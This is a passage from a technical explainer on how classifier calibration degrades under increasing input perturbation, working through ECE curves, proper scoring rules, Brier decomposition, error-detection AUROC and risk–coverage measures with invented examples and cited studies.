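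| 2 | 0.740 | 0.8100 | 0.0700 | 0.0355 | 0.0700 |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.7800 | 0.1200 | 0.0855 | 0.1200 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 0.7300 | 0.1800 | 0.1455 | 0.1800 |
| 5 | 0.430 | 0.6725 | 0.2425 | 0.2080 | 0.2425 |

The ECE slightly exceeds the overall gap at strengths 0 and 1, so at least one bin is still underconfident there. From strength 2 on, the two are equal and no bin is underconfident.

Over the whole sweep, accuracy falls by 0.383 and mean confidence by 0.175. Confidence therefore follows 46% of the loss in accuracy. In general, the share followed up to strength s is

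$$F(s) = \frac{\text{conf}(0) - \text{conf}(s)}{\text{acc}(0) - \text{acc}(s)}$$

A value of 1 means confidence has fallen as much as accuracy, and 0 means it has not fallen. A negative value means confidence has risen as accuracy fell. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows by the part of the accuracy loss not matched by a fall in confidence, here 0.383 × (1 − 0.457) = 0.208.

Calculated separately for each step, the share is 76% between strengths 0 and 1, then 40%, 38%, 45% and 48%. After strength 3, confidence follows accuracy a little better, but the gap grows faster because accuracy is falling faster. The 76% is unreliable because it comes from an accuracy loss of only 2.3 points. If the true loss were 1.3 points, the share would be 135%, and if it were 3.3 points, it would be 53%. F(s) is therefore only informative once the accuracy loss is much larger than its margin of error.

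A simpler check is whether confidence falls at each step as the perturbation gets stronger. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of microscope images of tissue, lists a network's confidence in each image from the mildest severity to the strongest and counts the swaps of neighbouring values needed to put the list in falling order. The list 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 needs one swap. The count detects rises in confidence where a pathologist would expect a fall, but it ignores the size of the changes. If a network's confidence fell steadily from 0.85 to 0.84, the count would be zero even if its accuracy had halved.

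### Choosing a point of departure

The invented curve has no sharp corner, so the tester needs a rule for deciding where confidence departs from accuracy. Stating the rule before the sweep prevents them from choosing one that suits the results. This section defines the point of departure as the first strength at which the overall gap exceeds its clean value by more than 0.05. In the invented sweep, the gap has risen by 0.0355 at strength 2 and by 0.0855 at strength 3, so the point of departure is strength 3.

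The tolerance of 0.05 is the tester's choice and has no special standing. Other tolerances give different answers for the same data.

| Tolerance | Point of departure |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | Strength 1 |
| 0.02 | Strength 2 |
| 0.05 | Strength 3 |
| 0.10 | Strength 4 |
| 0.15 | Strength 5 |
| 0.25 | None on this grid |

Any tolerance from 0.036 to 0.085 gives strength 3, so the result does not depend on the exact value of 0.05. A tolerance of a different order of magnitude would change it, so a report should include a table like this one or the full list of rises. The choice of tolerance can depend on how the system is used. If a clinic accepts automatic answers only above a confidence of 0.95, a few extra points of overconfidence could double the number of errors it lets through, so a small tolerance is better there.

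Sampling noise limits how small the tolerance can be. Suppose the rise in the gap has a standard error of 0.012. If the true rise at some strength were zero, the measured rise would still exceed 0.02 about 5% of the time, and this could happen at any of the several strengths in a sweep. A tolerance of 0.05 is more than four standard errors, so noise alone is very unlikely to exceed it.

The resamples from step 4 also give a margin of error for the point of departure. The tester applies the rule to each of the 1,000 resampled sweeps and counts how often each strength is the result. With the same standard error of 0.012, about 11% of the resamples would give strength 2 and nearly all the others strength 3. The tester could also interpolate between grid points, which puts the crossing at a strength of about 2.3, but that figure is more precise than the data justify and has no clear meaning on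 a scale of severity levels.

A stricter rule would require the whole 95% interval for the rise to be above the tolerance. At strength 3 the interval runs from about 0.062 to 0.109, so this rule also puts the point of departure at strength 3. However, the result depends on the size of the test set. A smaller test set has wider intervals, which move the point of departure to a higher strength and make the model look more robust.

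The rule above compares each gap with the clean gap, so it measures whether confidence tracks changes in accuracy. A user may care more about whether confidence is close to accuracy, in which case the tester can look for the first strength at which the gap itself exceeds 0.05, which is strength 2 here. The two rules differ most for a model that is underconfident on clean data. If its clean gap is −0.10 and its gap at strength 2 is zero, the first rule reports a departure at strength 2 or earlier, even though calibration has improved. Both rules detect only overconfidence. If underconfidence also matters, the tester should apply the tolerance in both directions.

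The rule uses the overall gap instead of the ECE because the gap keeps its sign, needs no bins and has no upward bias from noise. However, errors at different confidence levels can cancel in the gap, so the tester should also check the ECE at each strength. If the ECE is well above the size of the gap, the reliability diagram will show which bins cause the difference.

### Flat and rising curves

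Ovadia and colleagues describe the ideal as calibration that stays as constant as possible while the shift grows, so that users can rely on the confidence to reflect the loss of accuracy. If the model is also well calibrated, its ECE curve is flat and near zero. But the curve can also be flat because the perturbation barely affects the model, in which case the test gives little evidence of how well calibrated the model would be if its accuracy fell. If the curve is flat at a high level, the model was badly calibrated from the start. The accuracy and confidence lines distinguish the ideal case from a perturbation that has no effect, because they fall together in the ideal case and stay level otherwise.

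*CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of networks that extract features from medical images, found that corruption raised the ECE only slightly on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, by at most 0.038. On ISIC, which contains photographs of skin lesions, the ECE of two networks rose by 0.113 and 0.094 although they remained good at telling the classes apart. Across 43 combinations of network and data set, the loss of this ability and the rise in calibration error had a correlation of 0.63, so measuring one gives only a rough indication of the other.

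The curve rises in the invented sweep. This happens when accuracy falls faster than confidence in a model that is not underconfident to begin with. Confidence may fall too slowly, stay level or even rise. *NOVA* (2026) gives examples of the last two from language models that answer questions using retrieved passages. When the researchers added passages that contradicted the correct one, the models' mean confidence hardly changed but their calibration became much worse. When they added irrelevant passages, mean confidence rose.

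An ECE curve can also fall before it rises. Suppose a model's mean confidence is 0.80 at every strength and its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80 to 0.65, so its overall gap goes from −0.10 to zero to +0.15. If every bin's gap has the same sign as the overall gap, the ECE is 0.10, then zero, then 0.15. The ECE of zero is a coincidence, since mean confidence did not change with the perturbation.

### When the input carries no information

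At the far end of the scale, the perturbation may destroy everything in the input that could indicate the class. It is possible to work out what the ECE must then be. Assume that there are K equally common classes. Since the perturbed input carries no information about the correct class Y, neither do the model's chosen class ŷ and its confidence p̂, which depend only on that input. Whatever class the model chooses, it is right with probability 1/K. For any confidence p,

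$$P(Y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p} = p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\hat{y} = k \mid \hat{p} = p)\,P(Y = k) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\hat{y} = k \mid \hat{p} = p)\,\frac{1}{K} = \frac{1}{K}$$

Accuracy is therefore 1/K in every bin, apart from sampling noise. Confidence cannot be below 1/K, so no bin can be underconfident, nothing cancels, and the ECE is equal to the overall gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \frac{1}{K}$$

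With five classes, a model whose mean confidence stayed at 0.6725 would have an ECE of 0.4725 in this limit, while one whose confidence fell to 0.2 would have an ECE of zero. With 1,000 classes, 1/K is 0.001, so the ECE is almost the same as the mean confidence.

If the classes are not equally common, accuracy in the limit depends on which class the model chooses. For example, hiding every pixel turns all the inputs into the same blank image, so the classifier assigns them all the same class with the same confidence, and its accuracy is the share of inputs that belong to that class. The best it can do is return each class's share as that class's probability. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, identify this as the ideal prediction when the input is uninformative.

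There is evidence that networks often move towards this ideal. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text data sets and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data to varying degrees. They measured the difference by training a small separate model to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the networks' outputs were to the best constant prediction, the one a network would make if it had to ignore the input. For a classifier trained on the negative log-likelihood, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

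Kang and colleagues also looked for the cause. In networks trained on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, they found that signals from unfamiliar inputs became weaker in the later layers. The output then depended mainly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and these constants produced something close to the class shares. There were exceptions, including adversarial inputs. The experiments measured how close the outputs came to a constant, which does not determine the ECE at intermediate strengths because confidence can be falling and still be far above accuracy.

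*Exactness at Inference* (2026) contrasts networks that fall back to a constant with networks that extend the last straight piece of the function they learned. A softmax output is bounded, but if a network's raw scores keep moving apart, its confidence approaches 1 and the ECE approaches 1 − 1/K, the highest possible value in the no-information limit.

*Exactness at Inference* argues that falling back to a constant can be the more dangerous behaviour because a plausible value arouses less suspicion. This seems wrong for a classifier with many balanced classes, since a confidence near 1/K would fall below any sensible threshold. The concern is better founded when one class dominates. If 95% of patients in a screening programme are healthy, a model given only blank images could label everyone healthy with confidence 0.95. Its ECE would be zero even though it missed every patient with the disease.

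### Curves that fall at high strength

An ECE curve can rise and then fall because, near the no-information limit, accuracy is close to 1/K and can barely drop further, while confidence may continue to decline. Suppose that three settings beyond strength 5 took a five-class model's accuracy to 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20, and its mean confidence to 0.58, 0.42 and 0.28. The overall gap would be 0.28, 0.20 and 0.08, so calibration would improve over the last two steps even as accuracy fell to chance. For the invented classifier, ECE in the no-information limit will be below its strength-5 value of 0.2425 only if mean confidence has fallen below 0.4425.

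Calibration error sometimes peaks at a low strength, as Decker and colleagues found for a 50-layer ResNet when they masked parts of its input images. This can be the same rise and fall, only with an earlier peak. A mild perturbation may remove fine detail that the model needs to choose the right class, yet leave the image familiar enough that confidence falls only at higher strengths. If the peak lies at or before the first perturbed grid point, the curve appears to jump up from its clean value and then decline. The tester can add strengths between zero and that point to find out how early the error starts to rise.

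If the curve peaks early, testing only at the highest strength would give a falsely reassuring result. The point-of-departure rule is less vulnerable because it identifies the first strength at which the gap is too large, regardless of the gap at higher strengths. It can still miss a narrow peak between two grid points.

### Noise can flatten the rise

Estimation bias is larger when the true gap is small, so it can make a rising ECE curve look flatter than it is. Suppose a test set has 1,000 predictions in ten bins of 100, with the same true gap in every bin and sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the true gap rises from 0.01 at strength 0 to 0.10 at the highest strength, the measured ECE will rise, on average, from about 0.033 to 0.100. Because the measured ECE overstates the clean model's error more than threefold, a tenfold increase in error looks like a threefold one.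 Plotting the average ECE that a calibrated model would get from noise at each strength helps readers see which part of the curve is affected. This average can be computed with the simulation used for consistency bars.

The noise also changes along the curve as the confidences move between bins. A bin with n of the N predictions has noise proportional to 1/√n and a weight of n/N, so its contribution to the noise in the ECE is proportional to √n/N, which shrinks as the bin empties. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) rightly warns that the ECE is hard to compare between models with very different accuracies. However, it argues that an accurate model's ECE is raised by noisy bins at intermediate confidence, where the model has few predictions, and this doesn't account for the low weight of those bins. The invented classifier is much more accurate on the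 clean inputs than at strength 5, yet its noise floor is lower on the clean inputs. An accurate model may therefore have less noise in its ECE than a less accurate one.

### The ECE hides the sign of the gap

ECE can stay the same while a model changes from overconfident to underconfident. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives an example in which the researchers varied the share of wrong labels in a model's training data. Each point on the curve comes from a newly trained model, unlike in a perturbation sweep, but an ECE curve can hide this change in both kinds of test.

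| Wrong labels in training | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None added | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |

With 10% wrong labels, the gap between confidence and accuracy moved by 11.2 points, from clear overconfidence to clear underconfidence, but the ECE barely changed. At 40%, the model was far too underconfident, though someone used to overconfident networks might read the ECE as a sign of overconfidence. The study could not separate two possible causes: training on wrong labels, which teaches the model to spread its probability over wrong answers, and fitting the temperature on data that also contained wrong labels.

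Measures built on the ECE share this weakness. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about scientific images, defines calibration degradation as the drift of the ECE from its clean value. In the table above, this drift would be only 0.6 points at 10% wrong labels. Plotting the signed gap next to the ECE avoids the problem and requires no extra measurements.

### Pooling strengths can cancel errors

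Combining the predictions from all strengths can hide calibration error, because errors from different strengths can cancel, although the larger sample gives smoother reliability diagrams. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at each of two strengths, all with confidence 0.7. At the first strength 80 are correct, and at the second 60 are, so the ECE is 0.10 at both. In the pooled data, 140 of the 200 predictions are correct, which is 70%, so the pooled ECE is zero.

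Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that when errors cancel within a bin, it can be hard to tell whether a method has improved a model's calibration or only increased the cancellation. In a perturbation test, cancellation is a particular risk for a model that is underconfident on clean inputs and overconfident on perturbed ones.

If the bins are fixed and each strength has the same number of predictions, the pooled ECE is at most the average of the separate ECEs, for the same reason that the overall gap is at most the ECE. In the invented sweep, the six ECEs average 0.1163 and the pooled overall gap is 0.1145, so the pooled ECE lies between them. It is close to the average because the model is overconfident almost everywhere, but pooling hides the sixfold increase in ECE from strength 0 to strength 5.

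Because Borszukovszki and colleagues checked every answer by hand, they used only 36 images in their easier task and 29 in a harder one. With 36 images and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval is about 13 points on either side. Diagrams for single severities were too noisy, so they merged all the severities. In the easier task, mean confidence was above accuracy at every severity, so the merged diagrams probably give the right direction of the error, but they cannot show at which severity the error began.

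Pooling all strengths in one diagram does suit a user who receives a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs and cannot tell which is which. Such a user may want to know how often answers with confidence 0.7 are right across the whole mixture. The pooled diagram shows this, provided that the test contains each strength in the same proportion as the user's inputs.

### Summarizing a curve in one number

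Comparing many models usually requires a shorter summary than a graph, most commonly the average ECE over all strengths. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) computes the ECE with 15 equal-width bins at severities 0 to 5 and averages it over severities and corruption types. It also reports results for clean data and severity 5 separately, so that a good average does not hide poor calibration at the highest severity. For the invented sweep, the average is 0.116.

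The average depends on where the tester places the grid points. If the tester adds strengths 4.25, 4.5 and 4.75 to the invented sweep, with ECE interpolated linearly between the neighbouring points, the average rises from 0.116 to 0.148 although the model is unchanged. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) averages calibration measures over rotations from 0 to 350 degrees in steps of 10. A rotation of 350 degrees is only 10 degrees from upright, so the list of angles is not a scale of increasing strength. The average mostly describes large rotations, because 17 of the 36 angles turn the picture more than 90 degrees from upright and only three leave it within 10 degrees.

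The area under the curve removes the dependence on grid spacing. For strengths s₀ to s_J, the trapezoidal rule gives

$$A = \frac{1}{s_J - s_0}\sum_{j=1}^{J} (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\frac{\text{ECE}(s_{j-1}) + \text{ECE}(s_j)}{2}$$

Dividing by the length of the axis keeps the result on the same scale as the ECE. The area for the invented sweep is 0.111, and the three extra points leave it unchanged. But the area depends on the units of strength. If the six levels stood for noise amounts of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the same ECE values would give 0.161, because half of the axis would lie between the two strongest settings. The area is therefore most useful when strength is measured in physical units that matter to the user.

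The maximum ECE is the calibration error at the worst strength tested. It suits a system that must work at every strength, and Decker and colleagues have a mathematical reason to use it. They study methods that explain a prediction by masking many parts of the input, and their upper bound on how far miscalibration can distort an explanation depends on the largest calibration error among the masked inputs. In the invented sweep, the maximum is 0.2425, at strength 5. When a curve is still rising at the end of the grid, the maximum mainly reflects where the tester stopped. It also tends to be too high on a flat curve, because it comes from the strength with the most unfavourable noise.

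The average and maximum errors together give some idea of the curve's shape. For a simple network with mean replacement as the perturbation, Decker and colleagues found average KL-based errors of 0.042 on the Electricity data set and 0.041 on Covertype. The maxima were 0.153 and 0.080, so the error on Electricity was much more concentrated at particular strengths. *CRS-Bench* reports a similar contrast for one network on APTOS, a set of retinal photographs, where corruption raised the ECE by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. The average and maximum don't show at which strength the worst error occurs.

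A straight line fitted to the curve gives its average slope, and Borszukovszki and colleagues use such lines to judge whether the ECE rises with severity. They also report R², the share of the variation that the line explains, which ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 in their easier task and from 0.68 to 0.95 in the harder one. A curve that bends can still have a high R². The invented sweep has an R² of 0.93 and a slope of 0.042 per level, but its ECE rises by only 0.0045 in the first step and by 0.0625 in the last. Most of the rise comes after strength 1, whereas the fitted line shows a steady rise from the start.

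If the tester knows how often each strength occurs in use, an average weighted by those frequencies is more relevant than any of these. Suppose 70% of a camera's pictures are clean, 15% are at strength 1, 10% at strength 2 and 5% at strength 3. The weighted ECE of the invented classifier is 0.048, less than half the plain average. The same classifier would have an ECE of 0.12 where strength 3 is normal.

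## Measuring what calibration error leaves out

A classifier can behave like the forecaster who gives the same 30% chance of rain every morning. Suppose a developer keeps the invented classifier's answers but replaces every confidence with 0.813, the classifier's accuracy on the clean inputs. All 1,000 clean predictions then fall in one bin, where mean confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. The original confidences had a higher ECE but were more useful, because they were lower for likely errors than for safe answers.

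| Strength | Accuracy | ECE, original confidence | ECE, constant 0.813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.813 | 0.0405 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.790 | 0.0450 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.0700 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.1200 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 0.1800 | 0.263 |
| 5 | 0.430 | 0.2425 | 0.383 |

At every strength, the constant's ECE is 0.813 minus the accuracy, so its curve is the accuracy curve turned upside down. The constant would still score better in a test that stopped at strength 1. Taking the constant from separate data would do little to expose it, because sampling noise would raise its clean ECE to only about 0.01.

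Real methods can come close to assigning every answer the same confidence. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a study of language models, temperature scaling mostly chose temperatures between 5 and 10. These lowered all the confidences towards the average accuracy and gave a competitive ECE, but the confidences still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

### Proper scoring rules

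A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. It is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if every other statement costs more. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, is strictly proper. If an answer is correct with probability q and the model states p, the expected penalty is

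$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on p, so the penalty is lowest only at p = q. The negative log-likelihood is also strictly proper.

The ECE lacks this property. With unlimited data, honest probabilities have an ECE of zero, but so does a constant forecast equal to the accuracy. On a finite test set, honest probabilities can even score worse than a constant. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities of an event vary between 1/3 and 2/3. If each honest forecast has its own bin, every gap is at least 1/3, because the outcome is 0 or 1. A constant forecast of 0.5 has an error close to zero. Ordinary bins reduce the difference but don't remove it. With 1,000 honest confidences near 0.8 in 15 bins, the noise floor is 0.039, as calculated earlier, while a constant confidence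 of 0.82, which is 2 points too high, would have an ECE of about 0.021.

Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing every prediction with the mean prediction never raises the error on any known calibration measure, whatever the outcomes. For the ECE, this follows from the inequality for the overall gap.

One proposed measure does reward honesty. It splits the predictions at a random boundary, adds up prediction minus outcome on each side, squares the two sums, and averages the result over all boundaries. For a fixed event such as rain, its expected value is lowest only when the forecaster states the true probabilities. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that this guarantee is lost when such a measure is applied to a classifier's top confidence, because changing the probabilities can change the chosen class and therefore the event being scored. The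 paper derives a corrected version.

### Splitting the Brier score

For the event "the prediction is correct", the Brier score separates into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\text{acc}_m - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here w_m is bin m's share of the predictions and acc is the accuracy on the whole test set. Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes it as the variance of the confidences after recalibration sets each one to its bin's accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

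The two invented tables give these values:

| Term | Clean | Strength 5 | Effect on the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0017 | 0.0639 | +0.062 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0.0299 | 0.0211 | +0.009 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1520 | 0.2451 | +0.093 |
| Brier score | 0.124 | 0.288 | +0.164 |

More than half of the deterioration comes from uncertainty, because whether an answer is right is harder to predict at 43% accuracy than at 81.3%. Miscalibration accounts for most of the rest. Resolution changes little in absolute terms, but it falls from 20% to 9% of its maximum, which is equal to the uncertainty. The confidences therefore separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

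A forecast that always reports the accuracy has no reliability penalty and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this as a minimum standard: a useful forecast's resolution should exceed its reliability penalty. The invented classifier meets the standard on the clean inputs but fails it at strength 5, where always reporting 0.43 would score 0.245. That comparison is a little unfair, since a developer would need labelled perturbed inputs to know the 0.43. The constant a developer would have, 0.813, scores 0.392 at that strength.

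Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that the ECE and the Brier score can rank confidence signals differently. They compared language models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly.

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
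|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement because its calibrated values stayed near the average accuracy. Agreement had twice the resolution, which more than made up for its larger calibration error.

The decomposition is exact only if all the predictions in a bin have the same confidence, as in the invented values above. For other cases, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derive a correction that adds the average variance of the confidences within bins and subtracts twice their average covariance with the outcomes. In their data on sea surface temperatures, the true Brier score was 0.19, but with a single bin the three terms added up to 0.25. Narrower bins reduce the discrepancy. In a bin of width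 0.2 with evenly spread confidences, it is about 0.003 in either direction, depending on whether accuracy rises with confidence inside the bin or stays level.

Under strong perturbation, the correctness version of the score can also improve as the model gets worse, because uncertainty peaks at an accuracy of 50% and shrinks as accuracy drops further. A five-class model that guesses and reports a confidence of 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.16, close to the 0.152 of the constant on clean inputs. The multiclass Brier score avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of all the classes with the correct label. Ovadia and colleagues use that form but divide by the number of classes, which Brier's original formula does not do, so published values may be on different scales.

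*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split to every strictly proper score. For the negative log-likelihood, the reliability term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity used in the KL-based calibration error. The paper also shows that if one forecast contains all the information in another, its resolution is at least as high. If the forecasts are miscalibrated, however, the more informative one can still have a worse total score, because poor reliability can outweigh good resolution. Different scores may also rank two models differently.

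### Error-detection AUROC

The *error-detection AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties. A value of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

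The clean invented data contain 813 correct and 187 wrong answers, which form 152,031 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer is in a higher bin in 61.7% of the pairs and in the same bin in 29.1%. Pairs in the same bin are ties and count as half, so the AUROC is 0.617 + 0.291/2 = 0.762. At strength 5 it is 0.664. The constant has an AUROC of 0.5 at every strength, because all its pairs are ties.

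Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used this measure to test whether a network's largest class probability can be used to detect its errors. The AUROC was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, even though the mean confidence of the wrong answers was 86%, 80% and 66%. They treat this high confidence in wrong answers as a sign that the probabilities are misleading when taken directly. But it does not prove miscalibration, because a calibrated model also makes some errors at high confidence.

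Any strictly increasing change to the confidences, such as squaring them all, leaves the AUROC the same. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, to compare signals that may be well ordered but on the wrong scale. Temperature scaling can reorder the confidences, and so change the AUROC, when there are more than two classes. For example, a classifier has confidence 0.787 with scores of 2, 0 and 0, and 0.730 with scores of 1, 0 and −5. At T = 5 the confidences become 0.427 and 0.472, so their order reverses.

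The AUROC is informative only when there are enough errors. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.49 for a model's nearly constant stated confidence and 0.92 for its token probabilities on clean pictures, but only about one answer in 100 was wrong. A high AUROC is also less impressive than it sounds when errors are rare. On MNIST, where 1.69% of answers were wrong, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 97% but an area of only 48% under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of flagged answers that are wrong against the share of errors found.

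A tester should compute the AUROC separately at each strength. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.813 on every clean input and 0.43 on every input at strength 5. These confidences cannot separate correct predictions from incorrect ones at either strength, yet the AUROC on the combined data is 0.70, because the model is less confident on the perturbed inputs, where it makes more errors.

### Risk–coverage curves

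A system that passes doubtful cases to a person keeps only the answers above a confidence threshold. *Coverage* is the share of answers it keeps, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those kept. The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

On the clean invented inputs, the error rate is 18.7% at full coverage, 12.6% when the system keeps only its most confident 85% of answers, and 8.0% at 70%. At perturbation strength 5, it is 57.0% at full coverage, 52.9% at 85%, and still 40.0% at 35%. A constant confidence score gives a flat line, because choosing among tied answers at random does not change the expected error rate.

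Like the AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidences, but it also reflects accuracy. The next table compares four sets of confidences for the same answers at strength 5.

| Confidence at strength 5 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate, top 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2425 | 0.288 | 0.664 | 40% |
| Each bin's accuracy | 0 | 0.224 | 0.664 | 40% |
| Always 0.43 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.5 | 57% |
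| Always 0.813 | 0.383 | 0.392 | 0.5 | 57% |

The original confidences are miscalibrated but fairly well ordered, and replacing them with the bins' accuracies corrects the calibration without changing the order. Always reporting 0.43 is calibrated but uninformative, and no rescaling can fix that because every prediction has the same confidence.

Even a well-calibrated model can have to discard many correct answers to reduce its error rate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it lost about 28% of them, and the loss fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95.

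The usual summary is the *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC), the average selective risk over all coverages. For the invented data, it rises from 0.095 to 0.458. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts the area of an ideal curve, in which every wrong answer ranks below every correct one. The difference, called excess AURC, depends on accuracy as well as ordering. For the uninformative constant, it is 0.168 on the clean inputs and 0.363 at strength 5.

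Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the AURC gives too much weight to errors at the very top of the ranking. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds 0.0075 to the AURC and an error in 500th place adds 0.0007. They propose averaging the share of all inputs that are both wrong and kept, which they call the AUGRC. With accuracy a, it equals

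$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For the invented classifier, this rises from 0.054 to 0.245. If accuracy had fallen to 43% while the AUROC stayed at 0.762, it would have reached 0.221, so about an eighth of the added risk comes from poorer ordering and the rest from lost accuracy.

Traub and colleagues found that the new measure substantially changed the ranking of confidence methods on five of six data sets. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) found close agreement between the new measure's ranking and that of excess AURC, with a correlation of 0.91. That study kept excess AURC because its main focus was low coverage. Excess AURC gives extra weight to confident errors, which is reasonable for a system that will act on only its most confident answers.

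### Choosing a measure

| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does a confidence of 0.9 mean a 90% chance of being right? | Reliability diagram, ECE and signed gap |
| Do wrong answers tend to have lower confidence? | Error-detection AUROC |
| If people can review 15% of cases, how many errors remain? | Selective risk at 85% coverage |
| Which model gives better probabilities overall? | Multiclass Brier score or negative log-likelihood |
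| What happens if the threshold stays at 0.8? | Coverage and error rate at 0.8 |

A tester cannot answer the last question with a risk–coverage curve, because the curve allows a different threshold at each strength. A deployed system usually keeps the threshold its developer chose on clean data. With a threshold of 0.8, the invented classifier's coverage falls from 70% to 35% between strengths 0 and 5, and its error rate rises from 8% to 40%. The tester should plot both quantities against strength, below the ECE curve. Without labels, the operator could see the drop in coverage but not the rise in error rate.

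## What published curves have shown for trained classifiers

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues set the pattern for later studies. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then ran both on 80 corrupted versions of the test images. They compared the plain networks with networks that used several methods for producing better probabilities. An *ensemble* averages the probabilities of ten networks that start training from different random weights. *Dropout* switches off random parts of one network and averages 128 such runs. *Variational inference* learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages over draws from those ranges. Last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference restrict the randomness to the end of the network.

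Their graphs show the ECE at each level, and their tables give its quartiles over all the corrupted versions:

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
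| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling's lower-quartile ECE was below the ensemble's, but its upper-quartile ECE was much higher. On ImageNet, three quarters of the ensemble's ECEs were at most 0.053, while three quarters of the single network's were at least 0.057. The quartiles combine corruption types and levels, so they do not show at which level the methods diverged. According to the graphs, the methods had similarly low ECEs under mild corruption, and the ensemble had lower ECEs than the others at higher levels.

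### Why ensembles did best on images

Temperature scaling and ensembles set the confidence in different ways. The temperature is one number fitted on clean data, so it cannot respond to a corruption. An ensemble's confidence depends on whether its members agree. If network m gives class k the probability $p_k^{(m)}$, then for M networks

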